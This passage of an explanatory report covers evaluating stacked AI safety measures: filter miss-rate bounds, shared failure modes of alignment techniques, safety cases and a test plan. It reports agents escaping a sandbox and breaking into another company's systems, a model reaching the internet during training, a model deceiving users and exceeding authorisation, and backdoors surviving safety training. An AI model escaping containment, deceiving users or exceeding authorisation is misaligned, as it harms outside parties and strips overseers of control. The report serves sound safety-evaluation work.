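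The failure is more striking because a seventh of the questions used to find the feature were harmful requests. The feature therefore partly reflected the difference between complying with such requests and resisting them, yet Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusal with it.

They then added a sentence to each harmful request, using praise, trust or disappointment to urge the model to comply. The table shows how much the refusal rate for these requests changed, in percentage points.

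| Model | Effect of ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning | Further effect of adding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35B-A3B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

The results under pressure supported the original hypothesis much more strongly. Adding the feature prevented about 57% of the loss of refusals in the 9B model and 95% in 35B-A3B, and the 2B model refused more often than it had before any fine-tuning. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that sycophancy was largely unrelated to refusal.

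These gains come from selected versions of the models, some trained with recipes that the researchers revised and describe as exploratory. The main experiments used one training seed, and the training data was deliberately sycophantic. In the two larger models, the method mostly prevented damage from that data, which is different from strengthening refusals in a model that has had ordinary safety training.

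The experiment is closer to a real pipeline than deleting activations, because its effects remain in the weights, but it does not show how reducing sycophancy would combine with refusal training, DPO or reinforcement learning. It also does not directly test the overlap score, since Wang and colleagues chose a direction for sycophancy but not one for refusal. A direct test would measure both directions before training, predict the side effect on refusal, and compare that prediction with the trained model's behavior under plain and pressured requests.

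## What tests of single components show about a whole pipeline

Without a reliable way to predict conflicts, developers often have a separate test result for each intervention and little evidence about the combination. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a GovAI review from August 2026, likewise describes the evidence and limitations separately for data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluations. A developer needs four further premises to conclude from such evidence that a whole pipeline is safe.

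| Premise | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|
| The effects combine as predicted on the chosen scale | Distillation lowered attack success on Mistral by itself but raised it when added to replay |
| The pipeline contains the same components that the developer tested | Later training erodes refusals, or compression restores unlearned knowledge |
| Each component receives the same inputs as in its test | A filter behind a refusal-trained model receives mostly the requests that the model failed to refuse |
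| The tests cover the conditions of deployment | A model passes all the standard prompts but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data |

A component can change without the developer changing it. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge of agent actions, an earlier version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the substitution showed up only in a field that recorded which model served each call. The substitutions were concentrated in one of the three collections of test cases, so without that field Yang might have mistaken the effect of a different model for an effect of the cases.

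Tests can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. In a post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says safeguards need to account for where a sequence of actions is leading as well as whether each action is allowed. A check that classifies every action correctly by itself could still approve a harmful sequence. After incidents with one such model, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The company now says an evaluation "should reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". It found that improving a model's results on evaluations built from real incidents also made the model safer in use.

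### What separate miss rates allow

Yang's rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%, which is 75 and 59 of the 560 cases. Those two rates alone are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0 to 10.5%. The joint rate is 0 if the rules catch everything that Opus misses, and 10.5% if the rules miss all 59 of the same cases. For any two filters,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

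Multiplying the two rates gives 1.4%, but the separate results don't make that figure more likely than any other value in this range. It happened to be close to the actual rate for the rules and Opus, and was far too low for two model judges.

With more filters, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is still the miss rate of the best filter. A developer who wants separate tests to guarantee a joint miss rate below 1% therefore needs one filter that achieves this alone. Testing filters in pairs gives a tighter limit. The rules and Opus jointly missed 7 of the 560 cases, so any larger stack that contains both would miss at most 7 of them, or about 1.3%. The joint false alarm rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, so seven filters that each block 5% of harmless requests could together block anywhere from 5% to 35%.

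Errors in the tests also affect the limits calculated from them. With 560 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Opus's miss rate runs from about 8% to 13%, and the rate could be quite different for other kinds of action.

These limits don't apply to training interventions, because calculating them requires components that read the same text and can only block it. A later training stage can undo an earlier one and introduce new failures, so any combined failure rate is possible, whatever the separate results for the two stages.

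### What each kind of test is good for

Component tests are still worth running, partly because a test of the whole system can hide the loss of a layer. For example, if an output filter stops nearly all harmful responses, the system can pass its test even though later training has weakened the model's refusals. An attacker who gets past the filter would then face little further protection. Testing the model without the filter would reveal the problem.

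Component tests also produce more information from the same number of requests. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, a test of 1,000 harmful requests gives about 100 misses to study. If three such filters missed requests independently, all three would miss only about one request in the same test, which is too few to estimate a rate or find a pattern.

Finally, developers can test a component before they have built the rest. A bad result may be enough to stop a release, though a good one is not enough to approve it. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra did and more often went beyond what they had authorised. The good results for GPT-6 Astra had not carried over to its successor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the decision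 and notes that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

Whole-system tests need no assumption about how the components combine. They also cover the connections between components, such as whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system that layers classifiers of the model's internal activity, reviewer models and investigative agents. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

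The replay is encouraging but covers one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the monitoring. Live agents, unlike recorded ones, might also have behaved differently under the new monitors. An incident in September gave better evidence, because nobody had staged it. A model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment failed, but the monitor and the human responder worked together as intended.

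Rare failures are the main difficulty for whole-system tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer who wants to show that fewer than one harmful request in 10,000 succeeds therefore needs about 30,000 test requests with no failures. The result still applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

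A failure of the whole system also does not identify its cause. To find the cause, the developer has to return to ablations, removing or replacing components one at a time. The whole-system result also describes only one combination of components, so it no longer applies when any of them changes.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how independent the main methods of aligning AI are. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if all ten techniques fail under the same conditions, the same as with only one technique.

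To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven general *failure modes*, defined as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, emerges early in training. Others include sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, and alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways. The next table counts the failure modes for three pairs of techniques, leaving out those that Dung and Mai marked as unclear.

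| Pair | Failure modes of each | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from AI feedback | 5 and 6 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Debate between AI systems, and representation engineering | 5 and 2 | 1 |

The techniques that fit most easily into current training share nearly all their failure modes. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breaking, changes a model's internal activity, while debate trains two systems to expose each other's errors in front of a judge. By contrast, these two techniques clearly share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique on the list except one proposed design for AI without goals of its own. Dung and Mai conclude that developers should prioritise techniques that fail under different conditions,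 even if they are somewhat less reliable.

The best reply is that layers can still reduce risk considerably when they are not fully independent. Two techniques that share a failure mode will not always fail together, because the failure mode only gives each one some chance of failing. Suppose a dangerous condition holds 20% of the time, and each technique then independently has a 50% chance of failing. If the techniques never fail otherwise, each fails 10% of the time overall, as in Dung and Mai's example.

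| Techniques | Chance that all fail, if independent | With the shared condition | If they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.02% | 10% |

Ten techniques with the shared condition are about 500 times safer than one, but the estimate that assumes independence is still wrong by a factor of about two million. Adding a second judge also helped in Yang's measurements, where adding Haiku to Opus halved the miss rate even though their misses were strongly correlated.

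The reply has a limit, because some conditions may defeat every layer with certainty. If such a condition holds 1% of the time, the risk cannot fall below 1%, however many layers a developer adds. Dung and Mai mention an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a planted backdoor. Their argument is therefore strong against a claim that stacking has made failure extremely unlikely, but weak against adding another layer. They support using several layers.

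Dung and Mai's table of failure modes is also theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising because these methods work so differently from training. Like component tests, it has the weakness of assessing each technique alone. Dung and Mai consider reinforcement learning from feedback and representation engineering largely compatible because both fit into the usual training sequence. But stages in the same sequence can still interfere, as DPO did with earlier refusals.

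### Safety cases and official requirements

Some developers have begun to organise their evidence as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has used a similar definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which requires the argument to show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". The argument would ideally end with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Both definitions concern a whole system in its setting, so a list of successful component tests cannot meet them without premises connecting the results.

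In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not deployment.

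Several of the guidelines are about single components. For instance, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, and developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that would block further progress. Another guideline recommends testing a combination by attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model from the same training run, which measures whether the current sandbox can hold the current model.

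OpenAI plans to pause all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team must also write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should use targeted ablations or repeated sampling to find the cause.

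Thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about the reliance on lists. The objection applies to any checklist of safeguards, because completing every item shows that each safeguard exists but is little evidence of what they achieve together.

OpenAI addressed the combination more directly in November, saying that it now evaluates at each stage "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. This is the right thing to evaluate, but testing the protections together gives stronger evidence than reasoning from separate results. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes some of this stronger evidence, because its sabotage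 test covered the production monitoring system as well as a purpose-built monitor.

Four outside organisations began assessing OpenAI's models under agreements signed in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes in full:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit subversion.
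- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Dividing a safety case into separate claims makes it easier to match each claim to evidence, but the evidence for different claims overlaps. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no subversion in evaluations or internal use would be much weaker evidence. A safety case also needs all its claims to be true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four key claims about an AI research agent. If each of four claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, by the same logic that gives the limits for filters.

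Legal requirements focus on when developers must revise an assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risk under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. It covers models deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its model reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider an update at least every six months. Developers also need to check for changes in the style of a model's reasoning, which could weaken a monitor without changing the model's capabilities.

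British guidance is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. OpenAI's public position goes further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

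### The rule for combination drugs

US drug law has a more specific standard for combinations. The regulation on fixed-combination prescription drugs (21 CFR 300.50) allows a manufacturer to put two drugs in one product if "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects". The combination must also be safe and effective, at the dosages used, for a significant group of patients who need both drugs. An ingredient can qualify by making the main drug safer, more effective or less likely to be abused.

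For harmful compliance, the first part of the rule would require a lower rate with both interventions than with either one alone. Testing this means ablating each component, and the effects do not have to add or multiply. The invented examples of interference and reversal would fail, because in each case one intervention alone did better than both together. A redundant pair could pass with a very small improvement if the test was large enough to detect it.

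The provision for ingredients that make the main drug safer also has a counterpart in AI training. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added distillation to replay on Mistral, the model became less resistant to attacks but over-refused less, a tradeoff a developer might reasonably accept.

For four interventions, this standard requires testing five versions of a model instead of all 16 combinations: the full system and four that each lack one component. If two interventions are redundant, though, removing either one alone may show little effect. The drug rule also covers only the ingredients of one product. Testing under it would not have revealed the danger of terfenadine with ketoconazole, which patients took as separate medicines. Similarly, a developer's tests cannot cover every filter, tool or further training that a customer adds after release.

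### A test plan for four interventions

A developer might build a pipeline that uses data filtering, refusal training, constitutional training and an output filter, in that order. The developer first writes down the outcomes, the scale and the claims it hopes to support. It might want to show that the system complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, that over-refusal is below 10%, and that every intervention contributes.

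The developer tests each component as soon as it exists. After pretraining, it measures hazardous knowledge. After each later stage, it measures harmful compliance and over-refusal. It tests the output filter on a labelled set of responses. These results can reveal a faulty component early, but they don't yet support a claim about the pipeline as a whole.

Next, the developer looks for interactions in small models. The output filter does not change the weights, so the developer needs only eight training recipes, one for each combination of the other three interventions. Testing every model with the filter on and off covers all 16 combinations. The earlier half-size design also had eight recipes but only one filter setting for each, so it could not separate some pairs of interactions.

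With four repeats, the developer would pretrain eight small models, four on filtered and four on unfiltered data. It would then train four branches from each, giving 32 finished models. The estimate of data filtering's main effect would still be based on eight pretraining runs rather than 32. This experiment could find large conflicts in the small models and identify pairs of interventions to check at full size, but it would probably miss modest conflicts.

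A second pretraining run at full size may be too expensive. The developer can instead start four branches from the one model pretrained on filtered data and test each branch on 3,000 jailbreak requests. Suppose harmful compliance is as follows.

| Training after data filtering | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 6% |
| Refusal training only | 12% | 4% |
| Constitutional training only | 16% | 5% |
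| Both | 10% | 4% |

The output filter misses 15% of the harmful responses from the branch with neither kind of training. Multiplying this by the fully trained model's 10% harmful compliance rate predicts a rate of 1.5% for the whole system. The actual rate is 4%, because the filter misses 40% of the harmful responses that the fully trained model still gives. The system meets the 5% target, with an upper 95% limit of about 4.6% for this model and set of requests, but by a much smaller margin than predicted.

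The table gives no evidence that constitutional training contributes to this outcome, since the rate is 4% with or without it when the other interventions are present. The developer would need to find a benefit elsewhere, perhaps in less over-refusal or less misconduct of other kinds. With only one training run per branch, the one-point difference from refusal training is weak evidence of an effect. Every branch included data filtering, so its contribution at full size was not measured.

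The last tests should use the version the developer will release, including any compression. Attackers who can see how the assembled system responds should try to defeat it, and testers should repeat standard questions with cues taken from the training data. If the developer will publish the weights, it should also train the model further and measure which of the interventions' effects remain, since models that match after SFT can diverge under later training.

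| Test | Claim it can support | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Each component separately | This component works under the conditions of its own test | The component or its inputs change |
| All 16 combinations in small models | These pairs show large interactions in models of this size | The training methods change |
| Four full-size branches, with the filter on and off | The output filter adds this much protection to this model | Any training stage or the filter changes |
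| Ordinary harmful and harmless requests to the release version | Failure and over-refusal rates are below these limits for similar requests | Any component changes |
| Attacks on the release version | Attackers with this access and effort succeeded this often | Any component changes, or a stronger attack appears |
| Further training of the release version | Safety survives this kind and amount of training | The model changes |

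The work needed to repeat a test depends on which component changed. If the developer replaces only the output filter, it can run the new filter on the responses it saved from the full-size branches, without training anything. The developer still needs new attacks, because attackers will adapt to the new filter. If the developer changes refusal training, it has to retrain every branch that used the old version and collect new responses, even if the new refusal training does better when tested alone.
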